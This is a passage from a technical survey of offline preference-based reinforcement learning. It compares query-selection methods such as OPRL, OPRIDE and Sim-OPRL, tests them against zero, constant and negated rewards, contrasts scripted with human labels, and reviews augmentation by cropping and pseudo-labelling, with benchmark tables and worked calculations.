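Suppose there are only two networks, and for one pair of clips they give A probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. The average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each separate prediction has an entropy of 0.29 bits. The information gain is therefore 0.71 bits, and the answer will be strong evidence against one of the networks. For another pair, the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45. The average is again 0.5, but each prediction is also close to 0.5, so the gain is only 0.007 bits. Both pairs have a disagreement of 0.25, the highest possible, although the clips in the second pair may be about equally good.

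### Selected pairs against random pairs

Shin and colleagues compared these scores with choosing pairs at random, which they treat as equivalent to T-REX. The labels were scripted and always favoured the clip with the higher true return. They trained the policies with advantage-weighted regression (AWR), an offline method explained below. In the table, a score of 100 means the policy did as well as one trained on the true reward, and 0 means it did as well as random actions. Each figure is an average over three runs.

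| Task | Random pairs | Ensemble, disagreement | Ensemble, information gain | Dropout, disagreement | Dropout, information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 | 88.0 | 61.3 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 | 52.6 | 44.4 |
| Half-cheetah, random recordings | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 | 84.4 | 91.7 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 84.2 |
| Robot in a kitchen | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 | 48.5 | 65.4 |

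They chose these five tasks because a constant reward did clearly worse on them than the true reward. Ensemble disagreement did best on three of the five. According to the paper's discussion, it beat random pairs on all five, but random pairs scored higher in the traffic task, 110.1 to 89.0. Dropout usually did worse than random choice.

The evidence for disagreement is weaker than it looks in the table. Shin and colleagues also report interquartile means, which give extreme runs less weight. In the medium maze these are 91.4 for disagreement and 90.6 for random pairs, so most of the 15-point gap probably comes from one bad run. The result also depends on how the policy is trained. When they replaced AWR with conservative Q-learning, which gives low values to actions missing from the data, disagreement scored lower than random pairs in both mazes (54.8 versus 87.0, and 33.1 versus 41.1).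 Information gain scored 100.4 and 115.4.

After ten rounds, reward models trained on pairs chosen by ensemble disagreement predicted preferences on unseen pairs more accurately than those trained on randomly chosen pairs, on all six tasks where Shin and colleagues measured this. In the medium maze, accuracy was 78%, against 69% with random choice. Accuracy was also higher in the traffic task, at 88% against 84%, even though the resulting policy was worse than with random choice. A reward model can improve on the average pair without improving on the comparisons that determine what the policy does.

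In a small study with human labels, six people each compared 100 random pairs from the medium maze. The program then trained on 15 of these, chosen either at random or by one of the selection scores. With all six people's labels pooled, disagreement had a raw score of 122.6 and random choice 122.5, compared with 134.6 for the true reward. With each person's labels used separately, random choice did slightly better on average, 119.75 against 117.25. So fifteen human labels were enough for a good policy, but careful selection added nothing. Shin and colleagues attribute this to the small pools, since searching 100 pairs offers less to gain than searching a whole archive. They used ready-made pools because the ensemble could not retrain fast enough while a person waited for the next question.

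Similar doubts have come up for language models, where *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared active and random selection of response pairs at equal labelling budgets.

### Behaviours that no recording shows whole

For the orbiting task, one of the researchers compared clips of the robot's short trips, and the trained policy then circled the maze counter-clockwise. All six people in the study also taught the orbit successfully. Policies trained on the same recordings, but with labels for other goals, traced a "Z" or a digital "2", or stayed near the top. In a version of the medium maze with a forbidden region in the middle, 25 selected questions were enough to train a policy that took a longer way around to the goal.

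AWR, for example, adds up the learned rewards that followed each recorded step and subtracts the average total from the same state. The difference is the step's *advantage*. AWR then trains the policy to copy the recorded actions, weighting each by e^(advantage/temperature), where the temperature is a chosen constant. Suppose half the recorded trips through a corner turn counter-clockwise and go on to earn 5, while the other half turn back and earn 1. The average is 3, so the advantages are 2 and −2. With a temperature of 1, the weights are about 7.4 and 0.14, and the policy turns counter-clockwise 98% of the time.

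The policy makes this choice separately in every state. It can follow one recorded trip to the corner, another along the next side, and a third around the corner after that. It can therefore complete a full circuit using only actions that resemble those in the archive.

The recordings must therefore include trips that run counter-clockwise along each side of the circuit and trips that turn the corners in that direction. The trips must overlap in velocity as well as position, because a robot that arrives at a corner too fast is in a different state from one that arrives slowly. The labelled clips can cover fewer states than the recordings, since the reward network generalises from them to similar states, but the labels must still show that the preferred direction changes from one side of the maze to the next.

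One test of such behaviour used a pole on a moving cart, with an archive of 1,000 recordings of random actions, each 200 steps long. In the recordings, the pole was near upright with the cart in view for an average of 23 steps. After OPRL learned from preferences for balancing, this rose to 111 steps. Preferences for spinning the pole counter-clockwise raised the time spent doing so from 72 steps to 190, and preferences for clockwise spinning raised it from 71 to 128. The random actions had covered the necessary states well enough for a large improvement, though in the balancing task the pole was still out of balance almost half the time.

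### Asking about good behaviour only: OPRIDE

OPRL tries to reduce uncertainty about the reward function, even where that uncertainty doesn't affect which policy is best. Yang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a choice between four actions. Two end the episode with an unknown reward between −1 and 1, and the other two lead to states from which a high return is available. A method that looks for uncertain rewards will query the first two, which improves the reward model but leaves the best policy unchanged, because no good policy would take either action.

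Their method, OPRIDE, compares value functions instead. The value of a state is the total future reward expected from that state. OPRIDE estimates it with implicit Q-learning, an offline method that approximates the value of the best actions in the data. In the example, the value of the starting state depends on the two promising actions, so uncertainty about the dead ends hardly affects it.

After each label, OPRIDE updates two reward functions and trains a value function for each. It then selects the clips A and B with the largest

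|(V₁(A) − V₂(A)) − (V₁(B) − V₂(B))|,

where V₁ and V₂ are the two value functions. Suppose that they give clip A values of 9 and 4, and clip B values of 3 and 6. V₁ then puts A ahead by 6 and V₂ puts B ahead by 2, so the score is 8 and the judge's answer will help to decide between them. If B's values were 7 and 2 instead, both functions would put A ahead by 2. The score would be zero, even though they disagree about the value of each clip.

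OPRIDE also changes how the policy trains on the learned reward. In each batch of recorded steps, it lowers the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.7 for the 30% on which its Q-value estimates vary most. A next state with an estimated value of 10 then contributes 7 instead of 9.9. This is a form of pessimism, but it works only when future values are positive. If the next state's value were −10, the lower discount factor would make the action look better. The theory rules this out by assuming rewards between 0 and 1, but a reward learned from comparisons has no fixed zero point.

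Yang and colleagues prove a bound on how far the learned policy falls short of the best one. One part of the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of recordings and another with the square root of the number of labels, so four times as many labels halve the second part. This bound applies to a version of the method that runs its chosen policies and collects labels on the resulting behaviour. If all the labelled clips come from the existing recordings, the bound has an additional term, which grows with the largest ratio between how often the best policy visits a state and how often that state appears in the recordings. If the best policy spends 10% of its time in a state that makes up 0.1% of the data, that ratio is at least 100. More recordings reduce this term, but more labels do not.

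With ten scripted labels per task, OPRIDE averaged 67.3 on ten robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark (calculated from the individual results; the paper prints 65.3). OPRL averaged 30.4, and Information Directed Reward Learning, an earlier method that also concentrates on telling good policies apart, averaged 57.0. On six maze tasks for a four-legged robot, OPRIDE averaged 56.8, OPRL 27.1 and Information Directed Reward Learning 52.8. These are averages over five runs. The comparison puts OPRL at a disadvantage because its set-up included only three rounds of active selection with one question each, so at most three of its ten labels came from its selection rule.

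A test on seven Meta-World tasks isolates the choice of questions better, because every version used the lowered discount factor. Averaged over the seven tasks, random pairs scored 58.1, reward disagreement 56.8 and OPRIDE's rule 83.5. Most of OPRIDE's lead came from inserting a peg, where it scored 79.0 and the others at most 13.8, and sweeping, where it scored 78.5 and the others at most 28.7. The evidence for the discount rule is less clear, because the scores listed for a version that penalises the reward instead are identical to those of a different method with random questions. That comparison therefore cannot separate the two changes.

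Going from 10 to 20 labels raised OPRIDE's score on a hammering task from 50.3 to 75.9, but 100 labels raised it only to 79.9. Yang and colleagues also recruited 15 people to compare clips from five Atari games, with 50 comparisons each per game. OPRIDE scored highest in all five, including 256.7 in Breakout against 125.9 for OPRL. Its main practical drawback is the training between questions, which grows by 10,000 steps with every label, so the tenth question requires 100,000 steps of value training.

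### Asking about simulated clips: Sim-OPRL

OPRL and OPRIDE can show the judge only what the archive contains. Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the archive to build a simulator and ask about behaviour inside it. Their method, Sim-OPRL, works as follows:

1. It trains five models on the recordings, each of which predicts the next state from the current state and action.
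2. It trains five reward models on the labels so far.
3. For each reward model, it finds the policy that does best in the simulator, with a penalty wherever the five prediction models disagree.
4. It simulates episodes of these policies and asks the judge about the two on which the reward models' predicted preferences differ most.
5. Once the labels run out, it trains a final policy with penalties for uncertainty about both the rewards and the environment.

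The method is thus more likely to show the judge an episode when uncertainty about its reward is high, and less likely when uncertainty about the environment is high. Without the second rule, it could use labels on simulated behaviour that would never happen in reality.

Simulation helps in a five-state example where every recording passes through one bad state, so comparing whole recordings reveals little about how bad that state is. The simulator can join pieces of recordings into a route that avoids the state, and the judge can compare it with a route that passes through the state. Sim-OPRL needed 4 labels to get within 20 points of the best policy on a 100-point scale, while OPRL with uncertainty-based selection needed 30 labels.

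The table gives the number of labels needed to reach the same target on this task and four others, averaged over six runs with scripted labels. The last column is for a method that collects labels on new behaviour in the real environment.

| Task | OPRL, uncertain pairs | Sim-OPRL | Live environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-state example | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Small grid world | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four-room maze | 53 | 41 | 25 |
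| Half-cheetah, random recordings | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Simulated sepsis treatment | 642 | 225 | 75 |

These experiments also support OPRL's original idea more strongly than OPRL's own experiments did. Random selection took 105 labels in the grid world, 92 in the four-room maze and 108 for the half-cheetah, so selecting uncertain pairs saved about a third or more of the labels. That seems to conflict with the Meta-World test, where choosing pairs by disagreement did no better than choosing them at random. One possible reason is that the Meta-World test allowed only ten labels, which may be too few for disagreement between reward models to be a useful guide. On the half-cheetah, Shin and colleagues likewise found a smaller benefit from selection when they started with 25 labels instead of 50.

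Pace and colleagues use two bounds to explain why simulated questions help. For OPRL, the error from having few labels is proportional to C/√n, where *n* is the number of labels. C is the average uncertainty about comparisons that involve the best policy, divided by the average uncertainty about pairs from the archive. If these averages are 0.4 and 0.05, C is 8, and OPRL needs 64 times as many labels as it would if C were 1. Selecting uncertain pairs can reduce C, but the theory does not guarantee this. The bound for Sim-OPRL does not include C, because its questions already concern policies that might be the best.

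The recordings still have to cover good behaviour, or the simulator will be wrong about it. Suppose the final policy may fall 20 points short of the best, and simulator errors alone account for 10 of those points. The number of labels required is then proportional to 1/(20 − 10)². If simulator errors account for 15, it is proportional to 1/(20 − 15)², four times as many. In practice, better recordings reduced the number of labels needed. On the half-cheetah, Sim-OPRL needed 50 labels with recordings of random actions, 36 with recordings of a moderately good policy and 30 when some recordings came from an expert. In the five-state example, however, recordings of only optimal behaviour made learning harder, because they all showed the same states and actions and so revealed little about the alternatives.

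No person judged Sim-OPRL's simulated episodes in these experiments. A program compared them by adding up their true rewards. Pace and colleagues suggest that simulated cases could be an advantage in medicine, because experts would not need access to real patients' records. But a doctor would have to compare two courses of illness that never occurred and, unlike the program, could be influenced by an implausible detail in one of them.

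## Testing whether the learned reward matters

OPRL evaluated a learned reward by the score of the policy trained on it, but that score also depends on the recordings. If they show mostly good behaviour, a policy can do well by staying close to them, whatever the reward model has learned. A simple control for this is to replace every reward in the recordings with zero or a constant, train the policy anyway, and see how much worse it does.

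### Zero and constant rewards

Shin and colleagues ran this control on D4RL, a widely used public collection of recordings for offline reinforcement learning. Its recordings of simulated walking robots include a "random" set from random actions, a "medium" set from a partly trained policy and an "expert" set from a nearly optimal one. They set the constant to the average true reward in the recordings. The table shows some of the results, each averaged over three runs of AWR, the offline method described in the previous section.

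| Recordings | True reward | Constant reward | Zero reward | Random actions | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 1,152.1 | 1,192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 | 0% |
| Hopper, random | 123.3 | 129.8 | 29.1 | 18.3 | 0% |
| Half-cheetah, medium | 4,096.0 | 3,984.4 | 3,898.3 | −285.8 | 2.5% |
| Half-cheetah, random | 11.0 | −49.4 | −48.3 | −285.8 | 20.0% |
| Merging traffic | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 117.0 | 57.7% |
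| Medium maze | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 | 86.3% |

The last column measures how much the policy loses without a meaningful reward. Write T for the score with true rewards, C with a constant, Z with zeros and A for random actions. Then

degradation = max(T − max(C, Z, A), 0) / (T − min(C, Z, A)) × 100%.

In the medium maze, the best score without a meaningful reward is 44.8, from random actions, and the worst is 30.5, from the constant reward. The degradation is therefore (134.6 − 44.8) / (134.6 − 30.5) = 89.8 / 104.1, or 86.3%. For the medium hopper recordings, the constant reward scored higher than the true reward, so the degradation is zero. Shin and colleagues found degradation below 5% on 10 of the 17 sets of recordings they tested.

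These results change how to interpret OPRL's scores, where 100 stands for a policy trained on the true reward and 0 for random actions. On the medium hopper recordings, OPRL scored 93.6 with pairs chosen by ensemble disagreement, but a constant reward would score 104, so OPRL's high score is not evidence that the learned reward mattered. In the medium maze, OPRL scored 86.4 and a constant reward would score −16, so the learned reward clearly mattered there.

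Shin and colleagues included tasks in their main comparison if the degradation was at least 20%. Two of the five tasks are doubtful. The robot kitchen is listed with a degradation of 25%, but its rounded scores are 0.3 with both true and zero rewards, which would imply no degradation. The half-cheetah with random recordings only just reaches the threshold, and AWR learned little there even from the true reward. It scored 11.0, while conservative Q-learning scored 3,140.7 on the same recordings. OPRL's score of 113.7 on this task therefore means it slightly outperformed a very weak policy.

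### Copying the recordings

AWR weights each recorded action by e^(advantage/temperature). If every reward is zero, every advantage is also zero, so every weight is e^0 = 1 and AWR imitates all the recorded actions equally. This is *behavioural cloning*, which can perform well if an expert made the recordings.

A constant reward has the same effect as zero rewards if all recordings that pass through a state continue for equally long. But it can distinguish between actions if some recordings end early, as they do for the hopper, a one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. Suppose every step earns 0.1, and two recordings pass through the same state, with the hopper falling 10 steps later in one and 30 steps later in the other. Without discounting, the totals are 1 and 3 and their average is 2, so the advantages are −1 and 1. With a temperature of 1, the weights are about 0.37 and 2.7,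 so AWR favours the action that kept the hopper upright for longer. This probably explains why a constant reward scored 129.8 on the random hopper recordings, while zero rewards scored only 29.1.

This matters for learned rewards because comparisons between clips of equal length don't determine the constant added to the reward at each step. If that constant happens to be positive, the hopper can learn to stay upright even if the reward model has learned nothing else. A negative constant would favour falling sooner.

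The outcome of the control also depends on the offline algorithm. On D4RL's "medium-replay" data for the half-cheetah, which cont ​ains the varied experience a policy collected during training, AWR scored 4,138.2 with true rewards and 3,934.7 with a constant reward. Conservative Q-learning scored 5,602.9 with true rewards and 1,145.4 with a constant. In the medium maze, another offline method, BEAR, scored 18.6 with true rewards and 29.8 with a constant. Random actions scored higher than both, so BEAR's results there are little help in judging a reward function.

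### Good policies from negated rewards

Copying does not explain every success. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained policies on zero rewards, random rewards and the true rewards with their signs reversed. They tested five offline algorithms on 15 D4RL datasets and 15 robot-arm datasets. The table shows D4RL results for ATAC, a strongly pessimistic algorithm, averaged over ten runs. A score of 0 matches random actions and 100 matches an expert.

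| Recordings | Behavioural cloning | True reward | Zero reward | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 48.1 |
| Half-cheetah, medium | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 41.4 |
| Half-cheetah, medium and expert mixed | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 41.0 |

On the medium hopper recordings, both wrong rewards produced better policies than the true reward, and much better ones than cloning. The true reward is higher when the hopper stays upright and moves forward, so the negated reward penalises both. Yet policies trained on the negated reward stayed upright for 998 of 1,000 steps on average, compared with 808 for the true reward and 457 in the recordings.

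Li and colleagues attribute this to pessimism combined with biased data. A pessimistic algorithm gives low values to actions that lead away from the recorded states, so it favours policies that can stay among those states for a long time. They call this tendency a survival instinct. In the hopper task, a policy stays among the recorded states by not falling.

For example, suppose the wrong reward is −0.5 at every step and the discount factor is 0.99. Staying upright forever then gives a total of −50. Falling after 10 steps gives −4.8 up to the fall, and then leads to states that aren't in the recordings. If the algorithm assumes a reward of −1 at every later step, this adds −90.4, for a total of −95.2, so staying upright is better. If it assumed zero after the fall, the total would stay at −4.8 and falling would be better. The pessimism therefore has to be strong enough to outweigh the wrong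 reward.

The recordings also have to make staying among familiar states a good strategy. The medium-replay hopper recordings show many ways to stay upright, including poor ones, so policies trained on the wrong rewards did much worse. All half-cheetah episodes last 1,000 steps, so their length doesn't indicate quality. With the mixed half-cheetah recordings, a policy could stay among familiar states by behaving well or badly, and negating the reward cut the score from 91.5 to 41.0.

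Two details of the experiments limit these findings. Li and colleagues used the true score to tune the algorithms separately for each kind of reward, which someone without the true reward could not do. They also removed the recorded falls from the hopper and walker data when they used wrong rewards. This made little difference to ATAC, which still scored 88.1 on the medium hopper recordings with the true reward and no falls. But on the medium walker recordings, removing the falls cut conservative Q-learning's score with true rewards from 81.4 to 2.1. Its score of 2.0 with zero rewards there is therefore not evidence that it needs a correct reward.

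### When a wrong reward is enough

Li and colleagues also prove that a policy trained on a wrong reward can be nearly optimal under the true one. The theorem has five main conditions:

1. The recordings cover what the truly best policy does.
2. The wrong rewards lie between −1 and 1.
3. The data are *positively biased*. Among policies that almost never leave the recorded states and actions, any that nearly maximises the wrong reward must fall short of the best true return by only about ε.
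4. The best policy for the wrong reward that never leaves the data is itself well covered. Allowing slightly more departures from the data raises the achievable wrong reward only slightly.
5. The algorithm is pessimistic enough. It must still do nearly as well as any well-covered policy if everything outside the data carries a large penalty.

Given enough data, the learned policy then falls short of the best true return by ε plus a small error, and it rarely goes outside what the data covers. The error shrinks as the dataset grows and as the algorithm becomes more pessimistic.

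The third condition is the hardest to satisfy, because it connects the wrong reward to the true one. If an optimal policy made all the recordings, the condition holds with ε = 0 for every wrong reward, since a policy can stay within the data only by acting as the optimal policy does. But the condition can fail if an expert occasionally took very bad actions, because those actions are then in the data and a negated reward can favour them. It can also hold for recordings of poor behaviour if bad attempts were cut short.

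Li and colleagues demonstrate this last case in a small grid world where the goal is to reach a key and avoid lava. Recordings end when the system touches lava, but a system that reaches the key can stay there indefinitely. A pessimistic algorithm reached the key under all three wrong rewards, while behavioural cloning failed.

### Reading a high score

A high score is evidence of a good learned reward only if the same algorithm does much worse on the same recordings with an uninformative one. Li and colleagues therefore recommend training on wrong rewards as well as the true one. They estimate the bias of a dataset as

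J\* / max(J\* − min(J_zero, J_random, J_negated), 0),

where J\* is an estimate of the best possible score and the other terms are the true scores of policies trained on the three wrong rewards. If J\* is 100, the medium hopper recordings have an estimated bias of 100 / (100 − 91.5), or 11.8, with ATAC. For the mixed half-cheetah recordings it is only 1.7, so they are a better test of a learned reward.

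The same task can be informative in one study and uninformative in another. Li and colleagues tested ATAC on peg insertion, one of the robot-arm tasks in Meta-World. ATAC succeeded in 92% of attempts with negated rewards and 82% with true rewards, while cloning succeeded in 58%. They had ended each episode at success and marked the goal as a state that lasts forever, while failed attempts ended after 500 steps. Successes therefore counted as longer than failures, a bias that they note Meta-World recordings generally lack without that marking. In OPRIDE's tests of peg insertion, however, its way of choosing questions did several times better than the alternatives with the same policy training, which suggests that the learned reward mattered there.

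If several reward models lead to equally good policies, they may all be accurate, or the recordings may make the reward unimportant. Training with zero or constant rewards can distinguish these explanations. Another useful test is to teach opposite behaviours from the same recordings, since no single constant reward could produce both. OPRL did this by training policies to spin a cart's pole in each direction.

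Among the D4RL tasks, the mazes are informative with AWR because the robot travelled to many different places, and the medium-replay hopper recordings are with ATAC. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) observed in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* that most offline preference studies had used D4RL. They built new datasets from Meta-World and the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of simulated control tasks, so that scores would depend more on the learned reward. Existing methods failed on many of these tasks, even with a large number of labels.

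The survival instinct is also a problem when the recordings are biased against the behaviour a user wants. Li and colleagues warn that even the correct reward may not produce that behaviour. For example, someone who wants the hopper robot to move backwards might sincerely choose the negated reward, but the policy trained on it hopped forward almost as well as an expert.

### Labels from a program and from people

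Scripted labels are a second reason for caution, because the same true reward generates the labels and scores the policy. Such a test shows whether a method can recover a known reward function, but human judgements may follow a different function.

Kim and colleagues collected labels from both people and a program for the same tasks. The people were the researchers, who judged three-second clips. Kim and colleagues describe the disagreement between the human and program labels as "quite high" on all tasks. In one pair of clips from a maze task with a four-legged robot, the program preferred the clip in which the robot was closer to the goal but had flipped over, while the person preferred the other clip. Part of the disagreement follows from the instructions, which told the human judges to mark down a fallen robot even if it was closer to the goal.

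The table shows the average scores of policies trained with three reward models: an ordinary network, a recurrent network that takes earlier steps into account, and the Preference Transformer, which a later section explains. Policies trained with the true reward averaged 58.8 on the maze tasks and 84.4 on the hopper and walker tasks.

| Reward model | Maze, scripted labels | Maze, human labels | Hopper and walker, scripted labels | Hopper and walker, human labels |
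|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 26.3 | 20.2 | 79.6 | 62.4 |
| Recurrent network | 39.0 | 24.3 | 85.6 | 71.0 |
| Preference Transformer | 50.0 | 49.4 | 80.1 | 83.7 |

The two simpler models did worse with human labels than with scripted ones, so scripted labels alone would have overstated how well they work with human labels. On the hopper and walker tasks, the Preference Transformer leads with both kinds of labels if one noisy dataset, the mixed medium and expert hopper recordings, is left out. When that dataset is included, the label source changes which model comes first. The Preference Transformer scored 39.1 on it with scripted labels, with a standard deviation of 29.3 between runs.

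Some of these tasks are also weak tests of the reward model. On the mixed medium and expert walker recordings, all three models scored between 108 and 111 with either kind of label, but Li and colleagues got 103.0 by cloning alone. The medium-replay recordings are more informative. Cloning scored only 26.7 for the hopper and 19.3 for the walker, while the Preference Transformer scored 84.5 and 71.3 with human labels.

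Labels from a few experts may not represent those of other people. *Uni-RLHF* (2024) provides an annotation platform, large crowd-sourced datasets and offline baselines for studying this. According to the paper, final performance with human labels can vary significantly with the experimental set-up and the number of annotators.

Scripted labels remain common in recent work. In 2026, OPRIDE and PreferenceEKF (Zhou and Biyik) both used them for their main comparisons and used human labels only in additional tests. PreferenceEKF had difficulty with crowd workers' choices, which scripted tests alone would not have shown.

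## Data augmentation: cropped clips, pseudo-labels and ranked lists

Human comparisons take time to collect, so a project may have only a few hundred, or even ten. *Data augmentation* makes extra training examples from the data already available. SURF, the best-known such method for comparisons of recorded behaviour, cuts shorter clips out of the labelled ones and uses the reward model to label more pairs. LiRE instead orders the questions so that one answer provides labels for many pairs. Comparisons of text need other techniques, which the section on language models covers.

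### SURF: cropped clips and pseudo-labels

In *SURF*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2022) assume that a person who prefers one clip to another would probably still prefer it if both clips began or ended slightly differently. They use *temporal cropping* to create more training data. For a labelled pair of 60-step clips, the program picks a random length between 45 and 55 steps and cuts a piece of that length from a random starting point in each clip, chosen separately. The cropped pair keeps the original label. Both pieces must be equally long because the Bradley–Terry model compares their total rewards. One labelled pair can produce 1,441 different cropped pairs, though they overlap heavily.

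*Pseudo-labelling* uses pairs that nobody has compared. The reward model predicts which clip the judge would prefer, and the program treats this prediction as a label if the model assigns it a probability above a threshold τ. Park and colleagues set τ to 0.999 for three tasks and 0.99 for the others. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a probability of 0.99 means that the clips' total predicted rewards differ by 4.6, and 0.999 that they differ by 6.9.

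The combined loss is

L(labelled pair, judge's label) + λ · 1[p > τ] · L(unlabelled pair, pseudo-label),

where L is the cross-entropy loss, p is the probability that the model gives to the pseudo-label, and λ sets the weight of the pseudo-labels, here 1. The term 1[p > τ] is 1 if p is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. Each training step works as follows:

1. The program draws a batch of labelled pairs and four times as many unlabelled pairs.
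2. It crops the labelled pairs.
3. It predicts a pseudo-label for each unlabelled pair from the full clips.
4. It crops the unlabelled pairs too.
5. It adjusts the network to lower the combined loss, leaving out pairs below the threshold.

Cropping the clips after the model predicts their pseudo-labels gives those labels more influence, because a label to which the model already gives a high probability hardly changes the network. If the model gives a pseudo-label a probability of 0.99 on the full clips but only 0.9 on the cropped ones, cropping makes the label's effect ten times as large. The pseudo-labels therefore also train the network to make the same prediction for a clip and its crops.

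Park and colleagues added SURF to PEBBLE, an online method that trains its policy in a live environment. A script supplied the preference labels. In Window Open, a Meta-World task for a robot arm, SURF with 400 comparisons did as well as training on the true reward, while PEBBLE alone needed 2,500. SURF matched training on the true reward in four of six Meta-World tasks.

They also tested pseudo-labelling and cropping separately on a simulated walker with 100 comparisons. Pseudo-labelling alone clearly improved on PEBBLE, cropping helped both with and without pseudo-labels, and the combination did best. The pattern was similar in Window Open and in a hammering task. The benefit was largest with 50 or 100 comparisons. Lowering the threshold to 0.95 hurt performance, as did adding random noise to the states instead of cropping.

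SURF was built for a setting in which the policy adds clips of new behaviour as it improves, and the judge keeps labelling pairs on which several reward models disagree. The judge can therefore correct the network when a wrong pseudo-label makes it overrate some behaviour, as in Christiano and colleagues' loop. A fixed archive still contains a vast number of unlabelled pairs, but they show no new behaviour. If the labels are also fixed, the judge can't correct a wrong pseudo-label. Cropping depends less on continued feedback because it uses only labels the judge has already given.

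### Cropping with a fixed set of labels

Hejna and Sadigh tested cropping on fixed recordings with real human comparisons, 100 or 500 per dataset. They cut 100-step clips to 64 steps and 50-step clips to 32, with the same starting point for every clip in a batch. The table shows results for their method, Inverse Preference Learning, with and without cropping, averaged over five runs.

| Recordings | Without cropping | With cropping |
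|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 70.46 | 73.57 |
| Hopper, medium and expert mixed | 51.26 | 74.52 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 58.50 | 59.92 |
| Walker, medium and expert mixed | 108.91 | 108.51 |
| Lifting a cube, skilled operators | 98.0 | 97.6 |
| Lifting a cube, mixed operators | 84.8 | 87.2 |
| Moving a can, skilled operators | 68.6 | 74.8 |
| Moving a can, mixed operators | 53.2 | 57.6 |

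Cropping raised the average from 74.2 to 79.2, but more than half of that gain comes from the mixed hopper recordings, where results varied widely between runs. Without that dataset, the average rises only from 77.5 to 79.9. Cropping may matter more for an ordinary reward network. Hejna and Sadigh's ordinary network scored 70.2 on the medium-replay hopper recordings, where Kim and colleagues had reported 11.6. Hejna and Sadigh attribute such differences to careful tuning and cropping.

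The assumption behind cropping fails when a few steps decide the comparison. Suppose the true rewards in clip A are 0, 0, 0 and 5, while clip B earns 1 at every step. An accurate judge prefers A, whose total is 5 to B's 4. Cropping both clips to their first three steps leaves totals of 0 and 3, but A is still labelled as the better clip. Under the true reward, the loss is 0.31 on the full pair and 3.05 on the cropped pair, so training on the crop pushes the network away from the true reward. The network can lower this loss by overestimating the reward for A's first three steps. That may do little harm if those steps usually lead to success, but it will mislead the policy if the same opening often ends in failure.

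SURF's crops are gentler, since every crop keeps the middle 30 steps of a 60-step clip. However, only about one crop in ten includes the clip's last step, which may be the one that shows whether the robot succeeded. Cropping is also unsuitable for rewards that depend on earlier events, which the next section covers.

### How confident mistakes spread

In pseudo-labelling, the same model produces the labels and learns from them. Suppose a few labels have led a reward model to favour hoppers that lean forward, and its score for a hopper that is about to fall is 4.7 higher than its score for a stable one. The model's probability that the first hopper is preferred is then 0.991, so the pair passes the 0.99 threshold and training widens the gap. Similar pairs with a gap of 4.5 had a probability of 0.989 and just missed the threshold. The same training can widen their gaps too, so that they pass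 the threshold and receive the same wrong label.

A single human label could stop this, because a label that contradicts a prediction of 0.99 changes the network about 99 times as much as a pseudo-label that confirms it. But a fixed dataset may not contain such a label.

The threshold is also a poor measure of how much evidence supports a prediction. Training on a few consistent labels tends to scale up all the rewards, which can push a prediction past the threshold without any new evidence.

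*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports results for SURF on fixed recordings with only ten labels per task, and introduces VOTP, a method that takes its pseudo-labels from video features. The table shows the paper's results with implicit Q-learning, averaged over five runs. A script provided the labels, except on the medium-replay hopper recordings, where people did. The fifth column shows the results when a program labelled the extra pairs using the true reward.

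| Task | Ten labels only | SURF | VOTP | Extra pairs labelled from true reward | Zero reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 36.5 | 9.3 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 28.0 | 87.5 |
| Hopper, mixed | 89.1 | 65.5 | 105.7 | 101.9 | 53.6 | 104.5 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 32.4 | 64.9 | 66.3 | 66.9 | 19.4 | 72.6 |
| Walker, mixed | 103.4 | 103.2 | 108.1 | 109.6 | 100.7 | 109.9 |
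| Opening a door | 36.8 | 74.4 | 84.0 | 90.4 | 59.6 | 79.2 |
| Opening a drawer | 36.0 | 57.6 | 71.2 | 80.4 | 61.0 | 83.2 |
| Sliding a plate | 15.2 | 23.2 | 57.6 | 62.4 | 38.4 | 56.0 |
| Sweeping | 36.0 | 40.8 | 57.6 | 59.0 | 46.6 | 65.6 |

SURF did better than a reward learned from ten labels alone on five of the eight tasks, including all four robot-arm tasks. It did worse on the hopper, which Luu and colleagues attribute to wrong pseudo-labels that reinforce themselves. On the robot-arm tasks, the reward learned from ten labels alone always did worse than zero reward, and SURF beat zero reward only on the door. On the other three, it would have been better to ignore the learned reward. The extra pairs themselves were useful, since labeling them with the true reward gave much better policies on most tasks.

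### Better pseudo-labels for fixed recordings

One remedy is to filter pseudo-labels more strictly. *LEASE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) trains a model of the environment on the recordings and uses it to generate new clips of the current policy. Three reward models then label these clips, whereas in Sim-OPRL, which also simulates clips, a judge labels them. LEASE keeps a pseudo-label only if the average probability is above 0.85 or 0.95, depending on the task, and the three predictions vary little. On three tasks for a simulated robot hand, this raised the accuracy of the pseudo-labels from 85.4% to 87.4%, so about one in eight was still wrong.

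LEASE's benefit depended on the offline algorithm. With conservative Q-learning on six locomotion datasets, LEASE averaged 64.4 from 100 labels, compared with 59.4 without augmentation and 64.5 with 2,000 labels. Most of that gain came from one dataset with widely varying runs. With implicit Q-learning, LEASE raised the average only from 65.2 to 66.4, while 2,000 labels gave 77.9. It helped little on the mixed hopper and half-cheetah recordings. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of behaviour in those recordings, which also leaves the simulated clips with little variety.

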